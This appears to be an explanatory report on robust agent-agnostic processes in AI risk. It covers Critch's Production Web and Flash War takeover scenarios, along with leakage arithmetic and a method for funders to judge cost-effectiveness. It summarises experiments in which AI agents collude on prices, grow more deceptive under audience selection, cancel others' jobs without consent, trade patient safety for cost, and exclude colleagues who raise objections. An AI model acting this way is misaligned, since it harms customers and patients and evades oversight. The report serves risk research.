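# Reducing AI risk through robust agent-agnostic processes, and how to judge the cost-effectiveness of trying

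## What a robust agent-agnostic process is

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process in a group that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. The agents can be people, companies, governments or AI systems. Price competition among airlines is an example. Airlines can go bankrupt, enter the market or lose their chief executives to retirement, and those that remain will still face pressure to keep fares low as long as passengers keep buying the cheapest ticket.

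Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, introduced the term, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, in a post on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch argued that some of these processes could destroy humanity as AI systems take over more of the work in them, even if no single person, company or AI system were the cause.

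Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe on that scale. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider only human extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider sense that also includes futures where humanity survives but stagnates permanently or turns out badly flawed. The choice of definition affects which benefits a cost-effectiveness estimate counts. For example, AI could replace human participation in the economy, culture and the state so thoroughly that people survive but lose their influence over all three. Researchers now call that slow loss gradual disempowerment, and it can qualify as an existential catastrophe only in the wider sense.

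Critch and Krueger define alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. They observed in 2020 that researchers concerned with catastrophe had worked mostly on aligning one AI system with one person or institution. Single-system alignment means getting one AI system to do what its own user or owner wants. Critch's stories suggest that humanity could achieve this with many systems and still die out, though other alignment researchers dispute that.

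### A walk to a restaurant

Critch explains both parts of the term with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic because the roles of leader and follower persist while different people fill them. Whoever is in front takes more responsibility for the route and whoever is behind mostly follows, but people move between the front and back along the way.

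A process can be robust without being agent-agnostic, or the reverse. A tour group can carry on after losing a few tourists but not after losing the only guide who knows the city, so it is robust to some disturbances but depends on a particular agent. A line of people passing buckets to a fire is agent-agnostic because anyone can take any place in it, but it is not robust if there is nobody to replace a person who leaves. Only a process with both properties can withstand an attempt to stop it by removing or reforming one participant.

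Both properties come in degrees, and Critch writes that the roles are only "somewhat" agnostic about who fills them. Gilbert later explained in a comment that "agnostic" marks situations in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the decisive choices better than particular agents do. Someone studying such a market would ask whether it has monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator, before asking what any given firm will do.

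Someone who wants one member of the walking group to skip the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. A member who turns back alone loses the company and has to explain why, and the others will probably wait or call. Once the group changes its plan, these same pressures discourage anyone from leaving to go to the restaurant. The original agreement may also have been fragile, so that a new suggestion takes less effort than sustained pressure on one person. Critch thinks some processes that lead to extinction may be similar, in that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not stop them and might even be harder than changing the structure around all of them.

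The analogy is limited because friends on a pavement can all hear a new suggestion at once and lose little by taking it up, whereas rival companies don't discuss the choice together and have money at stake. How hard it would be to get all of them to change course is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from industry to industry.

### Control loops, and where they come from

A control loop brings the straggler back. A control loop is feedback that returns a process to its course after a disturbance, and a thermostat is a familiar example. Critch reasons that a robust process probably has some kind of control loop. In a market, the loop is competitive pressure. A company that produces more slowly than its rivals loses customers, then either speeds up or shrinks as its rivals take its share. In both cases, production as a whole moves to the faster method. Someone who has found the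 loop can therefore predict a broad outcome, such as machines replacing workers, without knowing which company or which jobs will go first.

According to Critch, mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs. Mechanisms are the rules of an interaction, in the sense used in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested participants would produce it. A field, in sociology, is a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains what people want and do better than free choice or chance does. So the rules set up an arena, the arena shapes the conduct of whoever enters it, and that regular conduct is the process. If this account is right, the rules are the place to intervene.

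A fatal crash in early 2018 illustrates the formula. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, recount how commentators first blamed the vision system of the Uber self-driving car. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Here the mechanism is the company's and the market's rewards for visible progress, the field is a workplace where everyone felt those incentives, and the process is a steady exchange of safety for speed. We can't tell from one crash whether other engineers would have made the same choice, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that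 more and better engineers might have helped. But new engineers with the same boss and rivals would have faced the same temptation.

### The Production Web

Critch's main illustration of a harmful process is a story he calls the Production Web, which he tells in four versions. Version 1a starts when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can automate nearly all of their own work by letting the software direct their staff. The tools spread through almost every industry and replace managers at several levels, sometimes up to the chief executive. Companies that hold back fall behind their competitors, which pushes them to automate too.

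The most automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with new "precision manufacturing" firms, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Eventually this network can run without input from outside companies. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

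Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its sector. Its actual objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practice early in the boom. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Human-run banks slow the companies down, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for an audit. Even worried board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The courts offer no remedy, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to keep people content. They gradually use up or destroy things that people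 need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. Coding assistants come first and engineers automate their own jobs, and a company in the web produces management software only later. In version 1c, human institutions resist more. Some banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on spending and objectives. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen theirs too or lose importance, and governments find they cannot shut the web down without a civil war.

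Version 1d is much faster. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that broker deals and hold money without human managers. By day 150 the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company. They win the public over with free houses and favourable news, and early in the second year three of them begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

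In all four versions, the pressure to produce stays the same and the economy moves toward more automation and less human control, until there are no humans. Somebody has to outpace the banks and regulators for the story to reach its end, but it doesn't matter who. The similarity between the versions shows what the claim means, but it isn't evidence that the real economy would behave this way, since one author chose all four endings. A later reviewer, who admired the post enough to assign it to everyone they mentored, thought its weak point was the assumption that a large part of the economy always can and does adopt the most efficient option. Real incumbents can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object.

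*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story in steps that are easier to test. AI spreads while it is helping its users. Control then passes gradually to machines because companies face competitive pressure to automate internally for speed and to prefer partners that are equally fast. People fail to agree on when, or how far, to slow down. Once the loop of production and consumption has closed, the companies in it have no commercial reason to protect human welfare. In the best case, people survive by shutting the web down, which causes decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine.

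Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible. People were able to step in and reverse the damage because the market still depended on institutions run by humans, an outside control that no longer exists in the Production Web.

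### The Flash War

In Critch's other story, Countries A and B each build AI to monitor foreign arsenals and deter attack. In one version, each country sets its system to respond to a perceived attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the other version, human officers watch the screens, under public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. The malfunction misinforms one of the teams, and the same war follows. Putting people in charge doesn't change the outcome if they obey their orders. Both versions share the process of deterring major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that one could also call the war an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But a false alarm can kill on this scale only because both sides have already promised to annihilate each other.

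### One system or many

All of these stories are multipolar: they contain several powerful actors and no dominant one. Critch and Krueger describe such situations more exactly by counting first the humans who delegate a task and then the AI systems that receive it. One person with one assistant is a single/single case. One person who directs a team of software agents is single/multi, a committee that shares one system is multi/single, and a market of companies that each run their own systems is multi/multi. An institution can count as a single human stakeholder if it is organised well enough to act like one.

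Critch and Krueger argue that single/single cases do not last, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories have a strong incentive to reproduce what it does. If the thesis is right, multi/multi would be the normal condition of powerful AI, and processes like the Production Web can arise only where there are many parties.

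Critch and Krueger decline to predict whether people would cope with that condition. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, as a hopeful example, because countries signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their discouraging examples are the flash crash and the First World War, when generals' tactics had not caught up with their weapons. They conclude that it is wise to work out solutions for the multi/multi case before the world needs them.

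### Harmful and protective processes

Calling a process "agent-agnostic" does not imply that it is good or bad, or that a person who wants to change it must ignore the agents in it. Critch stresses that not all RAAPs are bad. For example, he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, and he thinks AI developers should learn from organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods without disaster, because these organisations have their own control loops that keep them safe.

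A harmful process is a RAAP that pushes towards catastrophe, and a protective process is one that pushes away from it. We can lower risk by weakening harmful processes, say by making it less costly for a company to slow down, or by building protective ones. Agent-agnosticism helps with the second approach, because a safeguard that works whoever fills the roles can be built with little knowledge of any particular AI system. Critch and Russell point to food regulation in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration relies on testing and requires grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records. These requirements apply to new shops as well as existing ones. For a rule to become a protective process, it needs a control loop, such as inspectors whose careers depend on finding violations. Without one, it will last only as long as its first supporters keep defending it.

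Both routes rely on process-level interventions, which change the incentives or rules for everyone who could fill a role, whereas agent-specific interventions change a particular AI system, company or person. Critch compares the two perspectives to biology and chemistry, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. For the Production Web, an agent-level approach would be to ensure that the AI systems and companies all strongly prefer to keep humans alive and in charge, while a process-level approach would be to reduce competitive pressure and get them to deal with each other more cooperatively. Critch considers both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary, but he admits that nobody has yet worked out what a "tolerable level" of competitive pressure would be in any given industry.

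Agent-specific interventions are less effective when the process is agent-agnostic. If a funder persuades one company to stop a dangerous practice and competitors pick up its former customers, part of the benefit disappears. Leakage is the share of an intervention's direct effect that others undo by taking over the role. Process-level work can leak too, for instance when companies move to a country that has not adopted the rule, as in version 1c.

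### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch had several predecessors. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, used "Moloch", the name of an ancient demon, for competition in which whoever sacrifices some other value gets ahead, until everyone has sacrificed it. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagined a steel company and a mining-robot company that buy only from each other and grow forever without serving anyone. He thought such a loop would form only by accident, since companies ultimately exist to meet human demand, and he expected superintelligence to arrive before an economy of this kind could. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described "structural" risks, which changing one agent's behaviour would barely reduce. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. The sociologist Charles Perrow had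 argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex systems with tightly coupled parts will eventually fail catastrophically. Critch added an emphasis on how interchangeable the agents are and on the control loops that keep a process going.

### The decision for a funder or researcher

Someone with money or working years to spend on AI risk has to choose between process-level work and work on particular AI systems, or decide how to divide resources between them. A common unit makes the comparison possible: the basis point of risk, which is one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%) of the probability of catastrophe. The question is then how much each option costs per basis point removed. The stories above cannot settle it, because a vivid process may carry very little of the total risk, or may be nearly impossible to shift. The steps come in an order because a poor answer at an early one can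 make the later ones pointless:

1. Check that the supposed process really would continue if different agents filled its roles. If it depends on one laboratory or one official, agent-specific work is the obvious remedy.
2. Ask whether well-aligned AI systems would stop the process anyway, in which case single-system alignment already covers it.
3. Estimate how much of the total risk from AI runs through the process.
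4. Choose an intervention, either one that reduces the competitive pressure behind a harmful process or one that builds a protective process.
5. Calculate what the intervention would cost per basis point of risk, after allowing for leakage and for the chance that it fails.
6. Compare that figure with the best available work on particular AI systems.

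## Checking that a process does not depend on who carries it out

To call something a RAAP is to predict what would happen if different people, firms or AI systems took part. The swap test is a way to check that prediction before spending money on it. It has five steps:

1. Name the outcome precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "Companies cut corners" is too vague, but "companies halve the time they spend testing a new AI system before release" will do.
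2. List the roles that produce the outcome and who fills each one. Suppliers, customers, owners and regulators belong on the list as well as the obvious competitors.
3. Take the participants one at a time. Ask whether the outcome would survive if someone else took over the role, and then whether it would survive if nobody did.
4. Find the control loop. What happens to a participant who deviates, and how soon?
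5. Write down in advance an observation that would show there is no such process.

In step 3, replacing a participant tests whether the process is agent-agnostic, and removing one tests whether it is robust.

### A worked example: German petrol stations

In 2017, pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to petrol stations in Germany. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on their margins. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the team looked for stations where at least two of four aspects of pricing changed abruptly within four weeks: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to changes in the oil price, and the response to changes in the weather. About 20% of stations met this test, according to a summary by two of the researchers (Clark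 and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). Stations that choose to adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect margins, so the team based its estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, as a sign of support from headquarters.

The outcome to test is a higher margin. Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose almost 40% where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. Assad and colleagues found no increase where only some had adopted.

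In these small markets, the price rise does not persist when one participant is removed. A single station that keeps its old way of setting prices seems to be enough to prevent the rise, so a campaigner in a town with two stations could try to persuade either one. Competition produces this harmful pattern without any agreement between the firms, but an agent-specific intervention could still stop it locally.

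The data also show a plausible control loop. Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that undercuts its neighbours wins few customers before they match it, so it has little reason to do so.

For step 5, the researchers had to rule out the possibility that the software raised margins by better judging what drivers will pay, without weakening competition. If that were the explanation, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rivals, but they didn't.

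The role of software vendors is unclear because the researchers could not see whether rival stations had bought the same software or different products. If most stations use one vendor, removing that vendor might end the pattern, and a regulator could deal with one company instead of every station. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of the software.

### A simple model of leakage

At the petrol stations, everyone in a small market had to take part before drivers paid more. But for some dangers from AI, a single company releasing a dangerous system may be enough. A simple model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how much this difference matters.

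Suppose that n firms could each take a dangerous step, each with probability p and independently of the others. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one takes the step is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten firms independently has probability p = 0.3 of taking the step, the chance that at least one does is 97.2%. If a funder persuades one firm never to take it, the chance is still 96.0%. If a rule instead cuts p to 0.1 at every firm, the chance falls to 65.1%. To do about as well by stopping individual firms, the funder would have to stop seven of the ten.

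| Intervention | Chance that some firm takes the step | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0 |
| Stop one firm | 96.0% | 1.2 |
| Stop five firms | 83.2% | 14.0 |
| Stop seven firms | 65.7% | 31.5 |
| Cut p to 0.1 at one firm | 96.4% | 0.8 |
| Cut p to 0.1 at five firms | 90.1% | 7.1 |
| Cut p to 0.1 at nine firms | 72.9% | 24.3 |
| Cut p to 0.1 at all ten firms | 65.1% | 32.0 |

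When the funder stopped the firm, risk fell by 1.2 points. It would have fallen by 30 points if no other firm had been able to take the step, so leakage is 96%.

In general, stopping one firm lowers the chance that at least one firm takes the step by p(1 − p)^(n−1), the firm's own probability multiplied by the chance that all the others refrain. Leakage is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that at least one of the others takes the step. It is 51% with three firms and p = 0.3, and zero with only one firm. Someone considering work on a single company can therefore estimate leakage by asking how likely it is that somebody else would take the step anyway.

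This argument does not favour rules over technical research, because what matters is how far an intervention spreads. Suppose that researchers publish an alignment method that cuts p from 0.3 to 0.1 at any firm that uses it. The method lowers the overall risk by 0.8 percentage points if one firm uses it, and by 32 points, the same as the rule, if all ten do. The tenth firm to adopt it makes the most difference, removing 7.7 points, almost ten times as many as the first. A cheap method that companies want anyway might spread further than a law that covers one country.

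Real firms' decisions are not independent, which can raise or lower leakage. When one firm stops, its customers may move to its rivals, which then have more to gain from the step. If p rose from 30% to just 33% at each of the other nine, the whole benefit would disappear. But if the other nine take the step only when a leader does, stopping the leader stops them all and there is no leakage.

The result also depends on how many firms it takes to cause the harm. If a catastrophe happens only when at least five of the ten take the step, its chance is 15.0% without intervention. Stopping one firm reduces that by a third, to 9.9%, and cutting p to 0.1 for every firm reduces it to about 0.2%. Both kinds of intervention do much better than before because no single firm can cause the harm. If the harm requires all ten firms, stopping any one of them prevents it.

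Firms can also use high leakage as an excuse not to hold back. Each of the ten firms in the first example can truthfully say that its restraint would lower the chance by only 1.2 percentage points. If all ten therefore carry on, the chance stays at 97.2%, but if all ten hold back, it falls to zero.

### Changing the AI system and keeping the market

In a laboratory market, researchers can change one participant and hold everything else fixed, which was not possible in the petrol study. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had the cheapest versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek set prices in a market with four firms. Each firm was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the firms could not communicate. Lee tried eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit firms earn under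 ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly.

When all four firms used the same model, the average score was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Two Gemini firms with two Claude firms reached 0.92, while a market with one firm of each kind reached 0.02. Having two GPT firms also kept prices from settling in most runs. On this evidence, monopoly profits fail the swap test because they depend heavily on which models run the firms.

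In all eleven combinations, however, the average price was above the competitive price of 1.33. It ranged from 1.41 in the fully mixed market to 2.62 in the all-GPT market, where prices drifted above even the monopoly price of 2.05 and drove customers away. Many individual runs did end near the competitive price. Two people who used "collusion" loosely could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same data, one because sellers rarely earned monopoly profits in some markets and the other because buyers overpaid on average in every market.

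It also matters which differences the substitutes have. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran markets mostly with two sellers, using agents built on an open DeepSeek model. Two patient agents, with instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon, settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The researchers then changed one agent at a time:

- An impatient agent in place of one of the two reduced the increase to 10%.
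- Limiting one agent's access to its competitor's past prices reduced it to 7%.
- A simpler trial-and-error algorithm reduced it to between 2% and 8%, depending on whether the algorithm went on learning.
- A smaller language model in place of one of the two left it almost unchanged, at 21%.

An investigator who varied only the size of the model would have concluded that the outcome was agent-agnostic, while one who varied only the algorithm would have concluded that it depended on the agent. A swap test should therefore use substitutes that are likely to fill the role in practice. If every firm in an industry will choose between three similar language models, it hardly matters that an older kind of algorithm would have behaved differently.

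People and AI systems are not always interchangeable either. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. The agents received a routing tip, and some groups also received a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. The warning made them crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all crowd onto one road.

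People in mixed groups increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Congestion works as a control loop among people, because some drivers switch roads when theirs gets crowded. That loop largely failed among the GPT agents. Evidence from markets run by humans may therefore mislead us about markets run by AI. A process that safely corrects itself today, as far as we can tell, could stop doing so when the participants change.

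### Competing for an audience

The agents in these experiments kept the dispositions their developers had given them. Competition can also change those dispositions if firms keep whatever wins customers and discard the rest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) built a small version of this selection process.

El and Zou used two open language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI system played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and chose one. They then trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate AI system checked the messages for deception and other harms before and after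 training.

The harms became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm type, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The table shows some of the results, each from a single trained model. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before training | After training |
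|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The effect mostly kept the same direction when the model was changed, as we would expect from an agent-agnostic process, but its size varied. On social media, training nearly tripled Qwen's disinformation but reduced Llama's by more than a quarter. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by more than half while sales barely increased, so a better chance of winning cannot be the whole explanation. The extra training may itself have made the model less careful. Some of the changes are also tiny in absolute terms. Llama's increase in the sales task amounts to about three more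 misleading pitches per thousand.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the claim that training made the text more persuasive. It doesn't show whether the behaviour would spread through an industry, because the researchers themselves selected the winning messages and trained the model on them. In a real company, someone might notice the false claims and reject them, if only for fear of legal trouble. The experiment included no equivalent of a firm that refuses, so it leaves the removal half of the swap test open.

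### Agents that share or cooperate

Groups can also produce bad results without rivalry between firms. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios to compare a single AI agent serving everyone with a group of agents, one per person, that could message each other. Users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, and there was never enough to satisfy everyone.

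Teams did worse than the single coordinator in all four environments. In the computing-budget environment, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and the coordinator 32%. In the clinic environment, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator did better with all five models tested.

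Different models failed in different ways. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. But with every model, the larger teams did worse than the coordinator. When participants behave differently and still get the same result, the cause is more likely to be how they are organized than any one of them.

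In some cases, however, the pattern was easy to break. At the clinic, a few extra instructions, such as to book an urgent patient before ending the call, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Agents that followed the instructions did not lose business to a rival, so the team was under no pressure to return to its old behaviour. Step 4 is useful because a bad pattern that survives a change of participants but has no control loop may need only a sensible instruction, while the same instruction would gradually stop working in a market that punished firms for obeying it.

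Agents with a common goal can fail as a group too. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one Claude agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two.

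The teams chose cost more often than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. All five are Claude models, so other companies' systems might differ further.

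Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the original difference. On the news task, the results consistently supported this explanation for only one model. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and to give every agent a written safety specification. Telling the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help.

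*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which agents in simulated consulting firms wrote business proposals together by email. Some of the requests invited unethical answers. When agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, the others ignored them, stopped emailing them and finished the proposal. Nobody had planned to remove the objecting agents, but their exclusion showed that the outcome did not depend on them.

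The result did not always hold when the model changed. The firms first ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and their ethics scores were 0.48 lower than a single agent's on a scale from 0 to 1. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 0.05. On a sepsis task it fell from 0.15 to 0.01, and on a news task it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models. Srinivasan and colleagues still found the sepsis problem with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, though they tested differently organised teams. Anyone who relies on a swap test of AI agents will have to repeat it whenever the agents change.

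### From simulations to whole economies

Each of these experiments holds fixed things that can change in a real economy. The simulated firms cannot go bankrupt, merge, lobby a government or lose a lawsuit, and no new firm can enter. Customers cannot organise a boycott, and owners cannot decide that they want something other than profit. A real control loop would work or fail through these channels. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which substitutions break it, but not how often the mechanism would prevail when people are free to respond.

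Small markets are also a poor guide to large ones. When Keppo and colleagues added a third patient seller to their market, prices rose from 22% to 36% above the competitive level, but they were only 11% above it with four sellers and 3% with five. Nobody would have predicted the last result from the first two. An economy has far more than five firms, with many kinds of product and several layers of suppliers.

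Field studies avoid some of these problems, but they exist only where someone has recorded the right data. Germany's disclosure rules gave researchers frequent records of petrol station prices. There is no comparable record of how much safety testing each AI company gives up under pressure from its competitors. For now, a funder has to combine laboratory evidence about mechanisms with whatever is known about real firms that deviated and what happened to them.

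### Do firms adopt the most efficient option?

The Production Web scenario requires companies that automate slowly to lose out quickly. Critics doubt this because inefficient firms may have loyal customers, a protected market or owners who are content with modest profits.

The evidence from petrol stations gives the critics some support. The software raised margins by about 15%, yet only about a fifth of stations showed signs of having adopted it. The method may have missed some adopters, and a station had less to gain if its local rivals did not adopt the software. Even so, the software did not spread through the whole industry as soon as it went on sale.

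Simple arithmetic also suggests that competition can be slow. Suppose, again as an illustration, that efficient firms have 10% of an industry's sales, that their sales grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's, and that nobody copies them. They would need about 440 years to reach 90%. With a 10% advantage they would need 46 years, and with a 50% advantage about 11. For a story like the Production Web to unfold within a few years, automated companies would need an enormous advantage, or the others would have to copy them.

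Advanced AI might work so much faster than people that a 50% advantage would be modest, and managers can buy the same software long before their company goes under. Investors can also replace managers who refuse. But these claims are about particular industries, and researchers can check them by finding firms that declined a profitable form of automation and seeing whether they shrank, changed their minds or carried on much as before. If most carried on, the control loop is too weak to make the process independent of who runs the firms.

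The objection has less force where one firm can do the damage alone. In the model with ten firms, however cautious and old-fashioned nine of them were, the tenth would still take the dangerous step with a probability of 30%. So it matters whether a supposed process needs most of an economy to take part, as the Production Web does, or only the most reckless firm.

### Bad trends that are not processes

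Someone who starts from a bad trend can easily find a RAAP to explain it, because almost any company has competitors and almost any decision saves somebody money. For example, if an account blames competition when a firm cuts its safety team, but calls it a temporary disturbance when the firm enlarges the team, it doesn't predict which the firm will do.

There are usually simpler explanations to exclude. Several firms may behave alike because they buy from one supplier or obey one badly written law. They may all be reacting to a change in interest rates, and the behaviour will fade when rates change back. Or one dominant company may set the pattern for the rest. These trends all look alike, and a funder who mistakes one for a RAAP could spend years on new industry-wide rules when a change at one supplier would have been enough. Calling a trend a RAAP can also excuse the people who made the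 decisions, by suggesting that anyone in their place would have done the same.

A RAAP is distinguished by its response to a disturbance, so the most useful cases are those where something interrupted the trend, such as a firm that held back for a year, a region with a different rule, or a new chief executive with other priorities. The case for a RAAP is stronger if the firm lost ground and then rejoined the trend, or if its rivals took over the work it had given up. If the firm's restraint lasted and others began to copy it, there may be no RAAP, or there may be one that favors restraint.

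The verdict can also become outdated. If only three companies can build a dangerous system and each has a 30% chance of doing so, stopping one of them has a leakage of 51%, and work on a single company may still be worthwhile. Once costs fall enough for ten companies to build it, leakage rises to 96%.

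## Would aligned AI systems stop a harmful process?

If every company and government had an AI system that did what its owner wanted, at least one system would presumably notice when a race or a market was heading for disaster and warn its owner. Aligning each system might then remove the danger, and process-level work would add little.

In 2021, alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano made versions of this objection in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, as did Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI could change economies and governments. Critch answered them at length. They didn't reach agreement, but they worked out that much of the dispute was about how large a disadvantage a competitor takes on by continuing to care about people.

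### Leaving the coordination to AI

Kosoy thought that the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants and DAOs in them were not serving their owners' goals. As Kosoy reconstructed it, Critch's argument had four steps:

1. Any method of aligning an AI system costs some capability.
2. Under competition, systems that don't cooperate with each other must give up alignment for capability or go out of business.
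3. Systems that do cooperate can strike deals that let all of them stay aligned.
4. Cooperative systems also do better commercially, so companies will adopt them once researchers know how to build them.

Kosoy saw merit in this but pointed out that people who already have aligned systems could take a shortcut and ask those systems to design the cooperative ones. Even an uncooperative system has a reason to rebuild itself as a cooperative one if it sees a small chance that its peers will do the same. Kosoy called this plausible and wanted more research on it. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives, all reasoning similarly, wouldn't propose a coordination scheme to their boards and then to each other.

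Today's agents don't do this reliably on their own. In one environment that Paliskara and colleagues built, four agents each had a repair to add to a shared program before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the achievable value, compared with 92% for a single coordinator. The coordinator nearly always took the most valuable repairs first, while the teams put pairs of repairs in the right order less than half the time. The teams reached 97% when the researchers gave every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead agent announce which repair to drop.

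These agents could follow a good plan but rarely came up with one, which supports only part of Kosoy's argument. The experimenters also had authority over everyone involved, whereas nobody has authority over a group of rival companies. More capable systems may well find a good plan themselves, but their owners would still have to accept it and trust the other owners to keep to it.

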